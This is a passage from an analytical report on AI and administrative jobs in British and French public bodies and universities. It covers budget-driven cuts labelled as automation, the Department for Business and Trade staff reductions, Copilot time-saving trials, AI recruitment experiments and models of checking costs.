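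French unions fear the same outcome. Writing for FO at the finance ministry, Kerhoas (2026) says in *L'IA en discussions à Bercy* that managers there used earlier software projects to cut posts in anticipation of "so-called" productivity gains. French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu has said AI "will now be taken into account in budget decisions" for 2027, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*. That could mean more money for software, smaller staffing budgets, or both. Otto and Donaghy observe that successful digital projects in Britain often lead to lost budgets and heavier workloads. A manager who expects this has good reason not to report any hours saved.

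Staff must also be able to do the harder work, and many have not had even basic AI training. Only 27% of the FDA members agreed that their employer had helped them develop the AI skills they needed. PoliticsHome reports that 49% of 3,000 members of Prospect, a union for mid-ranking and specialist civil servants, were not confident of getting the training they would need. In a French government survey, modernisation.gouv.fr's *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), 59% of respondents reported fewer tedious tasks, but only 31% said their employer had trained them. Because 89% of the respondents already used AI at work, these figures may overstate the benefits for public servants in general.

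A clerk would need more than a course in AI to become a caseworker. Handling complex cases requires knowledge of the rules and the authority to make decisions, and the work often belongs to a higher, better-paid grade. Cunéo and colleagues say that public administrations already find it difficult to redeploy staff. If the clerks cannot move up, an office may have too little work for its clerks and too much for its caseworkers. It can then hire caseworkers from outside and pay for them by closing clerical posts, so the clerks lose their jobs even if the total number of posts stays the same.

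## The case that budgets drive the cuts and AI supplies the excuse

Some people think that money decides how many administrative staff an institution keeps, whereas both those who expect AI to remove these posts and those who expect it to change them usually give a large role to the software's abilities. On the budget account, a university or ministry that is short of money first decides how many posts to cut, then says that technology will cover the work, often before anyone has tested whether it can. If the technology falls short, the remaining staff do the extra work or the public gets a worse service.

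Rose Luckin, emeritus professor of learner centred design at University College London, uses the term "AI washing" for cuts that employers present as automation but that really result from funding pressure, earlier over-hiring or high interest rates (quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI risk to university jobs despite staff believing roles are safe*, 2026). She thinks AI can rarely do a skilled professional's whole job, but expects managers under financial pressure to treat partial automation as grounds for cutting the job anyway.

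### Why the saving does not depend on the software

Suppose an admissions office has 15,000 hours of work a year, enough for ten posts, but the university decides to fund only eight. If the number of applications and the time each one takes stay the same, either the eight people work 1,875 hours each, a quarter more than before, or 3,000 hours of work goes undone. An AI tool would have to cut the time per application, including checking, by a fifth to make up the difference. But the university saves two salaries whether or not the tool manages this, so a finance director has little reason to wait for the results of a trial.

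AI also makes the cut easier to defend. A vice-chancellor who announces a move to AI is less likely to be asked who spent the university's money than one who says it has run out. The vice-chancellor can also promise that students will notice no difference, which nobody can disprove until the posts have gone.

Universities are under real financial pressure. In GB News' *UK universities face biggest crisis in decades as 30,000 jobs disappear*, Vivienne Stern, chief executive of the umbrella body Universities UK, blames the job losses on higher employer national insurance contributions and a sharp fall in overseas enrolments. Her organisation's 2026 survey cannot be used to test that explanation. According to Advance HE's *Governance News Alert*, it asked where universities had made cuts "due to financial necessity", so a university that had automated an office had little reason to mention it.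 Only 48 universities replied, about a third of the membership.

The National Audit Office expects more than 8,500 civil servants to leave central government under current exit schemes by March 2027. The schemes will cost £536 million, or about £63,000 per person, and departments are offering them while under orders to reduce their running costs.

There is also some evidence that remaining staff absorb the work. *HE has given me a good career* (Jump, 2026) found chronic overwork, very low morale and deep mistrust among university staff who had survived redundancy rounds.

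A deficit can also serve as an excuse, so a university's lack of money does not prove that finances explain every post it cuts. Robbins (2026), in *The outsourcing of my job mirrors what is happening in the UK*, argues that universities are using a short-term cash shortage to make lasting changes, including greater reliance on private providers. A critic quoted in Times Higher Education's *UK university job cuts put at 20,000 after full impact ‘hidden’* says it suits senior managers to maintain that the redundancies are "entirely about finances".

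### What university staff expect

In early 2026 Times Higher Education ran a survey on redundancies in British universities. The survey invitation, *UK university staff*, was open to current and former academics and professional services staff, who could answer anonymously. Times Higher Education reported that more than 900 people had responded by 26 February, shortly before the survey closed.

Fifty-five percent of respondents disagreed that they feared redundancy within three years "due to the rise of AI", 17% of them strongly, by the magazine's account. Another 14% agreed, just under 5% strongly agreed, and 21% had no view either way. Among professional services staff, 20% agreed, compared with 11% of academics. Senior managers were the most likely to disagree strongly (31%).

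Respondents chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not hold for university staff in general. The wording is a bigger problem, because someone who expects to lose their job to a deficit, with AI as the official reason, could truthfully answer that they do not fear redundancy due to AI. The 55% who disagreed therefore did not necessarily feel safe, and concern about job losses in general was widespread among respondents. One academic wrote that he did not see AI's capabilities as a threat, but thought "leadership will use it as an excuse to replace staff".

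Patrice Seuwou of the University of Northampton gave a similar warning when Times Higher Education asked him about the results. He thinks people may underestimate AI's indirect effect on jobs, because universities could use the technology to justify merging posts or giving remaining staff more work. Although Luckin thinks finance is the main cause of the losses, she considers many professional services functions more exposed to AI than senior academic roles, which she sees as relatively protected.

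### Cuts at the Department for Business and Trade

The most detailed British example comes from the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), which helped companies to grow and export. According to the National Audit Office's *Department for Business and Trade 2024-25* (2025), the government's 2025 spending review cut DBT's administration budget, most of which goes on staff, by 15% (£63 million) by 2029-30. Thomas describes in *Rachel Reeves's civil service cuts must be a spur for reform* how the chancellor wanted the same 15% cut from civil service budgets generally. So it is unlikely that anyone set DBT's figure by working out what AI could do there.

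The order of events also supports the view that the budget came first. By September 2025 the department had a target for staff cuts. That December, the National Audit Office wrote that DBT "is considering where it can use technology" to simplify its support for businesses. The department's other plans for saving money included reorganising, using fewer buildings, and spending less on human resources and finance.

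The civil service union PCS said the department planned to go from 8,000 staff to 6,500, with 900 posts going in the UK and 600 overseas. It also planned to close its Bristol office and possibly five others. The union's figures show how unevenly the cuts would fall:

| Part of the department | Planned cut in staff |
|---|---|
| Business intelligence and engagement team | 52% |
| Team helping smaller firms to export | 40% |
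| Business Group, which works with particular industries | 38% |
| Embassies, consulates and high commissions | 30% |
| Domestic and international markets and exports unit | 27% |

The department wanted to cut about a fifth of its staff by April 2027, well before the 15% budget cut takes full effect. The budget target alone does not explain a staff cut that is larger and earlier. Rising pay may account for some of the difference. The Institute for Government found that DBT had also grown by more than 8% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, so part of the cut may be a correction for over-hiring, which Luckin includes in her definition.

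International trade advisers, who help smaller firms find foreign customers and comply with foreign rules, were among those affected. The department employed 140 of them in January 2026, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Promotion* (2026). The minister, Chris Bryant, said he could not yet give the number of people who would be in particular roles that September. Newman's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) reports that by July the plan was to leave only a "skeleton staff" to cover England. These advisers are not clerical workers, so the case is better evidence of how institutions justify cuts than of what will happen to clerks.

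Matt Newman, the FDA union's officer for DBT, is a former international trade adviser, but he also represents people whose jobs are at stake. He says the department presented the changes as part of a programme of "digital and AI-enabled services". In his view, small exporters value advisers whom they trust and who understand their business, and a website or chatbot cannot provide that. He accepts that AI could make information easier to find and reduce paperwork, but he objects to employers using it as "a cover for workforce reductions or service withdrawal".

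The department gives a different account. When an MP asked how much money it had allocated for AI and digital technology to replace export support staff, Bryant replied in November 2025 that it used AI tools to improve its services, "but we are not replacing staff with AI and digital technology" (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, 2025). In another answer that day, also on Parallel Parliament, he said that the new export service "utilises technology" to provide more cost-effective support. The two answers are compatible if the technology helps the remaining staff do more, or if the department offers less personal help.

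Peter Kyle, then business secretary, gave two reasons for the cuts when a committee of MPs questioned him that month. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he said that DBT could not "stand aside" from the government's drive for efficiency, and that he wanted to concentrate staff on the most promising markets. He said he would have moved staff between markets this way even if he had not had to reduce their number. When the chair asked whether staffing might fall below a critical level, Kyle accepted that this was a risk and said he would not let it happen. He did not mention AI in that exchange.

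Staff numbers overseas fit his explanation better than they fit automation. From July 2024 to April 2026, locally based staff fell by 41% in Latin America and the Caribbean, from 220 to 129, but by only 3% in South Asia, from 93 to 90, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026). If software were taking over the work, cuts to similar jobs would probably be closer in size across the two regions, since the department could use the same tools in Bogotá and Delhi. Britain had just signed a trade agreement with India, and Kyle wanted staff there to make use of it.

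DBT is therefore an awkward example of AI washing. The programme may have been labelled "AI-enabled", but a minister told Parliament that AI was not replacing staff. Some of the work may instead go to other organisations. The government merged DBT into a larger department in July 2026, and HW Chamber's *DBT changes to DBIST and reducing numbers* says that chambers of commerce hope to do more to advise local firms. The merger will make it harder to tell from later staff totals how many posts the original plan removed.

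### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of cuts like these often conflate the claims that AI did not cause the cut, that AI cannot do the work, and that managers did not consult staff. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

Whether AI caused the cut depends on what the department would have done without it. There is good evidence that DBT would have cut staff anyway, and ministers and unions hardly disagree about this. The budget target came from outside the department, and Kyle defended the cuts without appealing to AI.

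Whether AI caused a cut is a separate question from whether it can do the work. A department might cut advisers purely to save money and then find that a chatbot answers most exporters' questions well. Another might cut staff because it believed a software supplier's promises about AI, then find that the product does not work.

Newman's evidence that AI cannot replace advisers is his own experience. It is more convincing for introductions and negotiations than for looking up a customs rule. A proper test would compare how similar firms fared with an adviser and with the online service. When an MP asked for an assessment of how the cuts would affect small exporters, Bryant's answer on Parallel Parliament described the new service but gave no assessment. In City AM's *British SMEs locked out of trade deal benefits as red tape bites*, the British Chambers of Commerce says new exporters need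 more help. Some of that help may not need to come from a person.

The dispute is partly about what counts as consultation. PCS complained that the department had made its plans without "meaningful consultation", though its statement also said that a consultation of all staff had begun. Two other unions wrote to the department's top official in September 2025. Bectu's *Prospect and FDA raise concerns over job cuts at Department for Business* (2025) reports their complaint that the department had given staff consultation documents without union input and had not answered requests for its reasoning. They also wanted "robust analysis" behind any claim that AI would make the department more efficient. If managers consult only after fixing the number of posts, staff can influence who leaves but probably not how many, which would be a fair complaint however well the software worked.

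The remedy depends on why the posts were cut and whether AI can do the work. If a deficit caused the cut, refusing to buy AI will not save the posts. If AI cannot do the work, the service needs people again, whatever the original reason for removing them. Better consultation might improve the plan, but it does not provide the money to keep staff.

### How a budget cut and automation can both be causes

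The best reply to the budget argument is that it explains how many posts are cut but not which ones. Suppose an institution has 20 enquiries clerks and 80 other administrators, and must cut ten posts to meet its budget. If it spreads the cut evenly, two clerks and eight others lose their posts. If it has a chatbot that answers routine enquiries, its managers might instead cut eight clerks and two others. The budget sets the total either way, but because of the chatbot, six more clerks lose their posts and six other administrators keep theirs.

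Ant Bagshaw, who wants universities to automate administration, would see nothing dishonest in this, because he sees the need to save money as the reason to automate. If the chatbot worked, the clerks would have a poor case for calling AI an excuse. If it didn't, managers would have chosen the clerks' posts to cut because of a mistaken belief about AI, which is still different from cutting posts at random to balance a budget.

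The long decline of junior posts in the British civil service also suggests that money is only part of the explanation. Administrative assistants and officers accounted for most of the fall in staff numbers from 2010 to 2016, according to the Institute for Government. Their numbers kept falling after 2016, even though the civil service was growing. In the year to 2025 they fell by another 4%, while the number of officials in the much more senior Grades 6 and 7 rose by 5%. Automation and grade inflation are likely reasons, but most of the decline happened before offices had language models.

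The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), offers better support for the budget view. *HMRC perm sec says AI adoption won’t reduce staff numbers* (Dunton, 2026) reports that HMRC's head, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in January 2026 that he expected it to be "broadly the same size in 2030" while using more AI. HMRC had just added 2,960 staff in a year, which the Cabinet Office attributed to hiring to tackle fraud and error. Where the government wants more work done and will pay for it, an office can adopt AI without shrinking. However, Marks's forecast covers only total staff numbers, so HMRC could still replace clerks with investigators.

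Budgets and AI are hardest to separate as causes of job cuts when a finance ministry reduces a department's budget because it expects AI to save money, which French unions fear will happen. A manager who then cuts posts can truthfully blame the budget, even though expected savings from AI are the reason it shrank. Measuring how much each contributed would require comparing which posts were cut at institutions that face similar financial pressure but use AI to different degrees.

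## How much staff time AI saves on recruitment, email and casework

When a finance director has fixed the number of posts, the remaining staff still have to get through the applications and emails. Whether they can depends largely on t, the staff time each case takes. Most of the evidence on how far AI reduces t comes from trials of assistants, which draft, summarise or search when asked. There is less evidence on agents that complete a whole step by themselves, and the best experiment on them concerns job interviews.

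### Trials of office assistants

The British government has tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers one of those organisations, and its conclusions are more sceptical. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, also took part. Its own evaluation, DWP (2026), compared users with colleagues who had no licence.

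*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with the same product at 66 large firms. France tested its own assistant on 10,000 officials from six ministries, including the one for higher education and research, according to *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* (Carbon, 2026).

The last column of the table converts each result into a share of a 7.4-hour day, or a 37-hour week.

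| Trial | Participants and dates | Source of the time figures | Time saved | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 officials, October to December 2024 | Estimates by 7,115 users | 26 minutes a day | 6% |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 officials, October to December 2024 | 300 one-week diaries | About 24 minutes a day | 5–6% |
| DWP | 3,549 officials, October 2024 to March 2025 | Survey of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks | 4% if 19 minutes is the daily total |
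| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 employees, six months each, September 2023 to October 2024 | Software logs | On email, 1.3 hours a week for everyone with access and 3.6 for regular users | 3–4% and 10% |
| French trial, in The Straits Times | 10,000 officials, ending in June 2026 | Probably set tasks | 12% of writing time, 16% of summarising time | 3–4% if these tasks fill two hours a day |

The Department for Business and Trade published the average time saved on each kind of task but no daily total. Multiplying each average by the number of times staff recorded that task gives about two hours per person a week, or 24 minutes a day.

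Excluding the figure for regular Copilot users, the savings are 3% to 6% of the working day, compared with the 20% the Tony Blair Institute had predicted.

Few clerks took part in the public-sector trials, although their jobs are the most at risk. Only 14 respondents to the Government Digital Service's survey were administrative assistants, the most junior grade. Administrative officers, one grade up, were less likely than the middle grades to agree that Copilot had benefited them. DWP gave licences only to central office staff, so nobody in a Jobcentre took part. When the French directorate DITP (2026) evaluated the assistant, 86% of its sample belonged to category A, the top tier of the civil service, and 3% to category C, the lowest.

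This could skew the results in either direction. A policy official writes a few long documents, while a clerk may answer 50 similar emails in a day. AI could save the clerk more time because the work is repetitive, or less because the office already has standard replies.

### Reported time and measured time

The British figure of 26 minutes a day comes from a single survey question. Users chose a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour" a day, and analysts took the middle of each band but counted the top one as 60 minutes, which understates the savings reported in that band. The low response rate is a bigger problem, as only about 36% of licence holders answered. If all the others had saved nothing, the average would fall to about nine minutes, or 2% of the day. That estimate is too low, because about 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once a month, but people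 who found it useless had little reason to respond.

DWP tried to correct for enthusiasm about AI by also surveying staff without Copilot licences. It asked both groups how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. Copilot users reported spending 10 to 12 minutes less than the other group before any adjustment for interest in AI, and 19 minutes less after it.

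The department explains this by saying that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, for example by polishing their emails, so a simple comparison understates the time they save. That is plausible, but DWP asked about people's initial interest only after they had been using Copilot for months, and those who liked it may have remembered being keener than they were. Users also had a reason to report good results, since 77% were extremely interested in keeping their licences.

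The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret. DWP describes it as the saving per day, but it is the average of estimates for eight tasks, which range from nine minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching. By these estimates, someone who did all eight tasks every day would save 155 minutes, more than a third of the working day. When DWP asked users directly, only 30% said they saved more than an hour. The result is good evidence that users spend less time on these tasks, but it doesn't reliably show how much time they save over a whole day.

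### Why one department was more sceptical

The Department for Business and Trade asked its staff to record each use of Copilot for a week, including how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. Unlike the other departments, it counted all the time spent on a task as a loss if the official threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available.

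This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. The saving on writing an email stayed at 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, because officials nearly always used those drafts and would have had to write the emails anyway.

After these corrections, the diaries still imply a daily saving close to the government-wide figure. But only 32% of licence holders returned usable diaries, and 82% of those who did had volunteered for the pilot. They each recorded almost one Copilot task per working day, while Microsoft's usage data show an average of 1.14 "actions" per licence holder per day. Because a single task can take several actions, the typical licence holder probably used Copilot less than the people who returned diaries, and saved less time.

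The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and had an analyst score the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
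| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one fast typist could change an average, so these figures are only a rough check on the diaries. They support the large saving on summaries but cast doubt on the 12 minutes saved per email, since Copilot users finished only 13 seconds sooner. One possible reason for the gap is that, in their ordinary work, officials used Copilot for the emails they found hardest to write.

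The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues of Copilot users had noticed no improvement. But the evaluators had not set out to measure productivity, so they could easily have missed a modest gain.

### What the software logs show about email

Dillon and colleagues randomly gave Copilot to half of the people who had agreed to join their study, and used Microsoft's software to record how long everyone spent on email. This kept volunteers' enthusiasm from skewing the comparison and avoided relying on guesses about time. Participants averaged 11.7 hours of email a week before the experiment, and access to Copilot reduced that by 1.3 hours. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment makes the result more trustworthy than any of the surveys.

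The larger figure of 3.6 hours is an estimate for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. It assumes that only these regular users saved time. The average saving across all licence holders was 1.3 hours, which implies that a licence turned about 36% of employees into regular users (1.3 ÷ 3.6). If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high.

The logs count a gap of less than 15 minutes between two emails as email time, even if the employee was doing something else. Copilot users dealt with their email in fewer sessions, so some of the fall in email time may be other work that the logs no longer count as email.

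Copilot users answered about as many conversations as before, so they did not save time by ignoring people. They also spent as much time in meetings as before, although they used Copilot most there. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, suggest that when AI takes the notes, people may move more work into meetings instead of shortening them.

Email time fell by 11% for everyone with access and by 31% for regular users. If the same percentages held for a clerk who spends 30 hours a week on a shared enquiries mailbox, the clerk would save about three to nine hours a week. That is doubtful, because most employees in the experiment found email a distraction from their main work and could skim it faster without harm, whereas an enquiries clerk has to find the right answer to each message.

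Self-reported savings can also be lower than measured ones. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, the savings from writing and summarising emails add up to about 13 minutes per person a week, compared with 78 minutes in the logs. People may not think to record the time they save by reading an email slightly faster.

Self-reported time savings on summaries and first drafts do look too high. Users in an earlier Australian government trial of Copilot thought it cut the time for these tasks by 50–70%, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. The French figures of 12% and 16% are far lower, and probably come from a test in which DITP had officials write a short note from a six-page document and reply to a chain of emails. The tools and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. The Australians, like the British officials who wrote test emails, gained little on correspondence,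 and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* call the effect on communication negligible.

How often people use a tool matters as much as what it saves each time. DINUM's *L'Assistant IA* reports just over half a million messages from 10,000 French users in the first six months, or about two per person a week. At that rate, a 16% saving on each summary adds up to only a few minutes a week. In the French government survey of public servants by modernisation.gouv.fr, 73% said AI had improved their productivity, but that could include people who save only five minutes a week.

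### Recruitment

The best evidence on recruitment concerns interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 they randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or the AI. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. A recruiter then reviewed each interview and the applicant's test score and decided whether to make an offer.

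Applicants whom the AI interviewed were more likely to receive an offer (9.73%, compared with 8.70% for the others), to start the job and to stay for a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. The AI therefore interviewed at least as well as the recruiters. Jabarian has since become an unpaid adviser to the company.

However, hiring did not get faster. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median wait for an interview was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 with a recruiter. But recruiters then took 6.69 days to decide after an AI interview, compared with 2.58 after their own. A recruiter who did not conduct the interview has to review it before deciding. The whole process took 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

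These are days of waiting. Jabarian and Henkel do not report how many hours the recruiters worked, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The median AI interview lasted 9.6 minutes. The voice agent had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI. If recruiters also take 9.6 minutes per interview and have to redo those 12%, the AI saves them about 14 hours per 100 applicants. If reviewing an interview takes them five minutes longer when they did not conduct it, they lose more than half of that saving.

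The money saved depends on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one, while an AI interview costs $1.30 to $3.03. With $10,000 in set-up costs, the AI pays for itself after 1,972 interviews in the best case and never does in the worst. These figures cover only the interview, not any extra reviewing.

Such a system would suit a university much less well, because universities recruit for many different jobs, often with only a few candidates for each, and someone would have to write and test an interview guide every time. Replacing a panel interview would save more, since one costs far more than $6, but panels use interviews partly to decide whom they want to work with.

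AI can also save time by improving the shortlist. In a randomised experiment with 36,862 applicants, adding an AI interview stage raised the pass rate in the final round by 20 percentage points (*Better Together* (2025)). If the rate rose from 30% to 50%, for example, an employer would need to interview two finalists for each one who passes, instead of three or four.

The evidence on scheduling is contradictory. British users reported that Copilot saved nine minutes on scheduling in the government-wide trial and 19 minutes a day at DWP, while the Department for Business and Trade recorded a loss of 36 minutes per task, based on only 14 diary entries. Employers can also avoid scheduling interviews by having applicants record their answers online at a time that suits them, though staff or software must still assess the recordings. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) say in *A Brave New World of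 Hiring* that recorded interviews are replacing many face-to-face ones.

The sifting trial closest to university recruitment is still the one on applications to an undergraduate research programme, whose coordinator finished the shortlist in a fraction of the usual time. A newer test shows why employers should be careful about relying on such a shortlist. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 600 constructed pairs of CVs and job adverts. In one procedure, the model judged each CV in a single step. In the other, one AI agent represented the employer and another the candidate, and they exchanged evidence before deciding.

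GPT-5.5 advanced 39.3% of applications with two agents and 33.3% with a single step, while Claude Opus 4.7 advanced 35.5% and 34.0%. Among 191 borderline pairs, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose much more, from 4.5% to 26.2%. The two-agent procedure also rejected some applications that the single step had let through, so it was not simply more lenient.

Who gets an interview can depend on how the software is set up, even when the model, the CV and the job are the same. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist won't see a good candidate whom the AI rejected. Reading a sample of the rejected applications would catch some of these mistakes but take up part of the time saved.

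None of these experiments timed the paperwork at the start and end of hiring, such as job descriptions, reference checks and contracts. Savings there could be large, though many would not need AI.

### Casework, checking and late errors

Figures on casework often describe how long the public waits. At Services publics +, the French feedback programme, average reply times fell from 19 days to three. *L’État s’engage pour rendre l’action publique plus simple, plus efficace*, an earlier French government statement, reports a smaller drop, from seven days to three after two months, among about 1,000 volunteers who used AI for half their replies. Either result is good for the public, but the wait can fall by days while t falls by only a few minutes, because a letter that takes 20 minutes to answer may sit in a queue for a week.

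How much t falls in casework depends above all on checking. The staff time per case, once AI has done the first attempt, is roughly

t = s × (c + f × r) + (1 − s) × f × L

where s is the share of cases that staff check, c the time each check takes, f the share of cases the AI gets wrong, r the time needed to correct a mistake found by checking, and L the time needed to put right a mistake that surfaces later. The formula assumes that a check finds every mistake.

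The Foreign Office's mailbox receives 30,540 emails a month, and its software chooses the right way to handle an email about 60% of the time. Suppose that sorting an email by hand takes two minutes, checking the software's choice takes one, and correcting a wrong choice takes one more. These times are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

| AI accuracy | Share checked | Time to fix a late error | Staff time per email | Staff hours a month |
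|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 2 minutes | 1,018 |
| 60% | All | – | 1.4 minutes | 713 |
| 99% | All | – | 1.01 minutes | 514 |
| 99% | One in 20 | 30 minutes | 0.34 minutes | 171 |
| 99% | One in 20 | 2 hours | 1.19 minutes | 606 |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 99% saves about 200 hours a month while staff still check every email. Checking only one email in 20 saves a further 343 hours if late errors are easy to fix. But if each late error takes two hours to fix, because someone has to trace the email, apologise and start again, checking every email takes less time overall. The break-even point is about 100 minutes per late error.

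Offices seldom know L, because the person who deals with a late error is often not the person who saved the time. In the Department for Business and Trade's test, for example, Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but the slides scored 1.5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the other slides. If a manager spends half an hour repairing such slides the next day, the author's diary still shows a saving.

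Staff also miss mistakes when they check Copilot's work. In the same department, 22% of those who kept diaries had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, 43% had not, and 11% were unsure. Some of the 43% may have used it only for safe tasks, such as improving the tone of an email, and others may have overlooked mistakes. In about half the diary entries on writing emails, staff spent less time on quality checks than they would have without Copilot. The drafts may have had fewer mistakes, or staff may have trusted them too readily.

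Checking AI output can also cancel out the time saved. One DWP official had to check whether Copilot's search results were relevant, and concluded that doing the job manually "would have been better". Official evaluations may not count this checking time. *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by the French inspectorates IGAS, IGF and IGA, criticises the state's standard method for evaluating digital projects because it leaves out indirect costs.

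### Assistants and agents

Nearly all these results predate capable agents. The British trials ended by March 2025. Dillon and colleagues' experiment began in 2023, when Copilot was new and the typical participant had only one close colleague with access to it. The French trial lasted until June 2026, but it tested a chat assistant that Carbon thinks serves officials' needs badly. The voice interviewer did complete a whole step by itself, but that step was only a short conversation that followed a fixed guide.

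The difference matters for t because a person using an assistant still has to open the email, ask for a draft, read it, correct it and send it. Even a perfect draft saves only the time spent writing. An agent can also look up the file, fill in the form and chase the missing document, leaving a person only to supervise and correct. The savings of 3–6% are therefore a poor guide to what agents could save from late 2026 onwards.

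Better software lowers f, the share of cases that go wrong, but does not by itself lower s, the share that staff check, because managers and rules determine s. French guidance is that officials should never let AI email the public unsupervised. In an office that follows this guidance, staff check every outgoing email (s = 100%), so t cannot fall below the time a careful reading takes, however good the agent becomes.

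## Whether saved time has led to fewer posts in comparable offices

Saved time reduces the number of posts only after an institution rearranges the work. In an invented example, a university recruitment service fills 1,200 vacancies a year and spends 10 staff hours on each, or 12,000 hours in total. At 1,500 hours per post, it needs eight posts. The service then adopts an AI tool that cuts 40% of the time from tasks that take six of those 10 hours. This saves 2.4 hours per vacancy, but checking the tool's output adds 0.6. Each vacancy now takes 8.2 hours, so the service needs 1,200 × 8.2 / 1,500 = 6.56 posts.

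The tool has freed 2,160 hours a year, the equivalent of 1.44 posts. Eight people share those hours, so each gains 270 a year, or six to seven hours a week.

| How the university organises the work | Hours of work a year | Hours staff can supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in each of eight departments | 1,230 per department | 1,500 per department | Every department still needs its post |
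| A pooled team of seven | 9,840 | 10,500 | One post can go, and 660 hours stay free |
| A pooled team of six | 9,840 | 9,000 | The team is 840 hours short |

With pooling, the university can cut one of the 1.44 freed posts, or slightly more if someone agrees to work part-time. It then has to dismiss someone or wait for a resignation.

A resignation can lead to a cut even without formal pooling. If one department loses its administrator, the other seven administrators could use their combined 1,890 spare hours to cover the 1,230 hours of work left behind. But their managers would have to agree to cover another department's vacancies, and the head of the department that lost its administrator will probably ask for a replacement.

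The wait for a resignation may also be long. At the University of Leeds, turnover in junior and middle grades was 5% to 8% a year, according to Verhamme and Britton. At that rate, a team of eight loses someone about every 19 to 30 months. Leeds departments used to recruit separately, but the university now hires groups of administrators who train together and rotate between departments. This required more consistent job roles. Leeds made the change to improve careers, but the arrangement would also make it easier to cover for a leaver without hiring anyone.

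Nationally, attrition can absorb a large reduction in jobs. Verhamme and Britton cite a forecast by the National Foundation for Educational Research that the UK will have 150,000 fewer administrative jobs by 2035 because of automation, while retirements alone create 1.9 million vacancies. Employers could make this reduction by leaving about one in 13 of those vacancies unfilled.

### Office software before AI chatbots

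Office work has already shrunk once as a share of US employment. Office and administrative support jobs rose from less than 12% of employment in 1950 to about 17% in 1980, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022). By 2019, after employers had widely adopted personal computers, the share had fallen back to its 1950s level. The timing suggests that computers contributed, but outsourcing or faster growth in other occupations could also have reduced the share.

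Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, tested the effect of software more directly. They used online job adverts from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016 to see when employers began asking for new software in a particular office job, then compared local labour markets with higher and lower adoption. A booming town may buy software and hire clerks at the same time, so Dillender and Forsythe used national adoption to predict how much software each area would take up. This removes much of the influence of local booms and slumps.

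Where adoption of the software was one standard deviation higher, employment in office support occupations was about one percentage point lower. These occupations make up about 13% of US employment, according to the Upjohn Institute, an American employment research centre. If the percentage point refers to all local jobs, the difference equals about one office support job in 13.

In the remaining jobs, employers that adopted new software asked for more skill and experience and added higher-level office tasks without dropping existing duties. Graduates in these jobs earned over 3% more. In other occupations, wages fell for people with and without degrees. Total local employment rose, but most of the gain went to college-educated women. The "modest positive effect" on employment in the NBER summary refers to all occupations together.

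The same software made office jobs both broader and fewer, so evidence that jobs are changing does not show that they are safe. The study is a better guide to the direction of the effect in a university than to its size, because its results are averages over all kinds of employers, most of them private, and the software of 2007 to 2016 could store and sort information but could not draft a reply to a letter. AI takes over more of the work than that software did, but a public employer may be slower to cut posts.

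### Whether software takes the easy or the difficult tasks

The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks automation removes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that where automation removed an occupation's inexpert tasks, those that need the least specialised skill, wages rose and employment fell. Where it removed expert tasks, wages fell and employment grew.

Their best-known comparison is between two kinds of clerk. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations between 1980 and 2018, with opposite results, which Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give as follows:

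| Occupation | Change in wages | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

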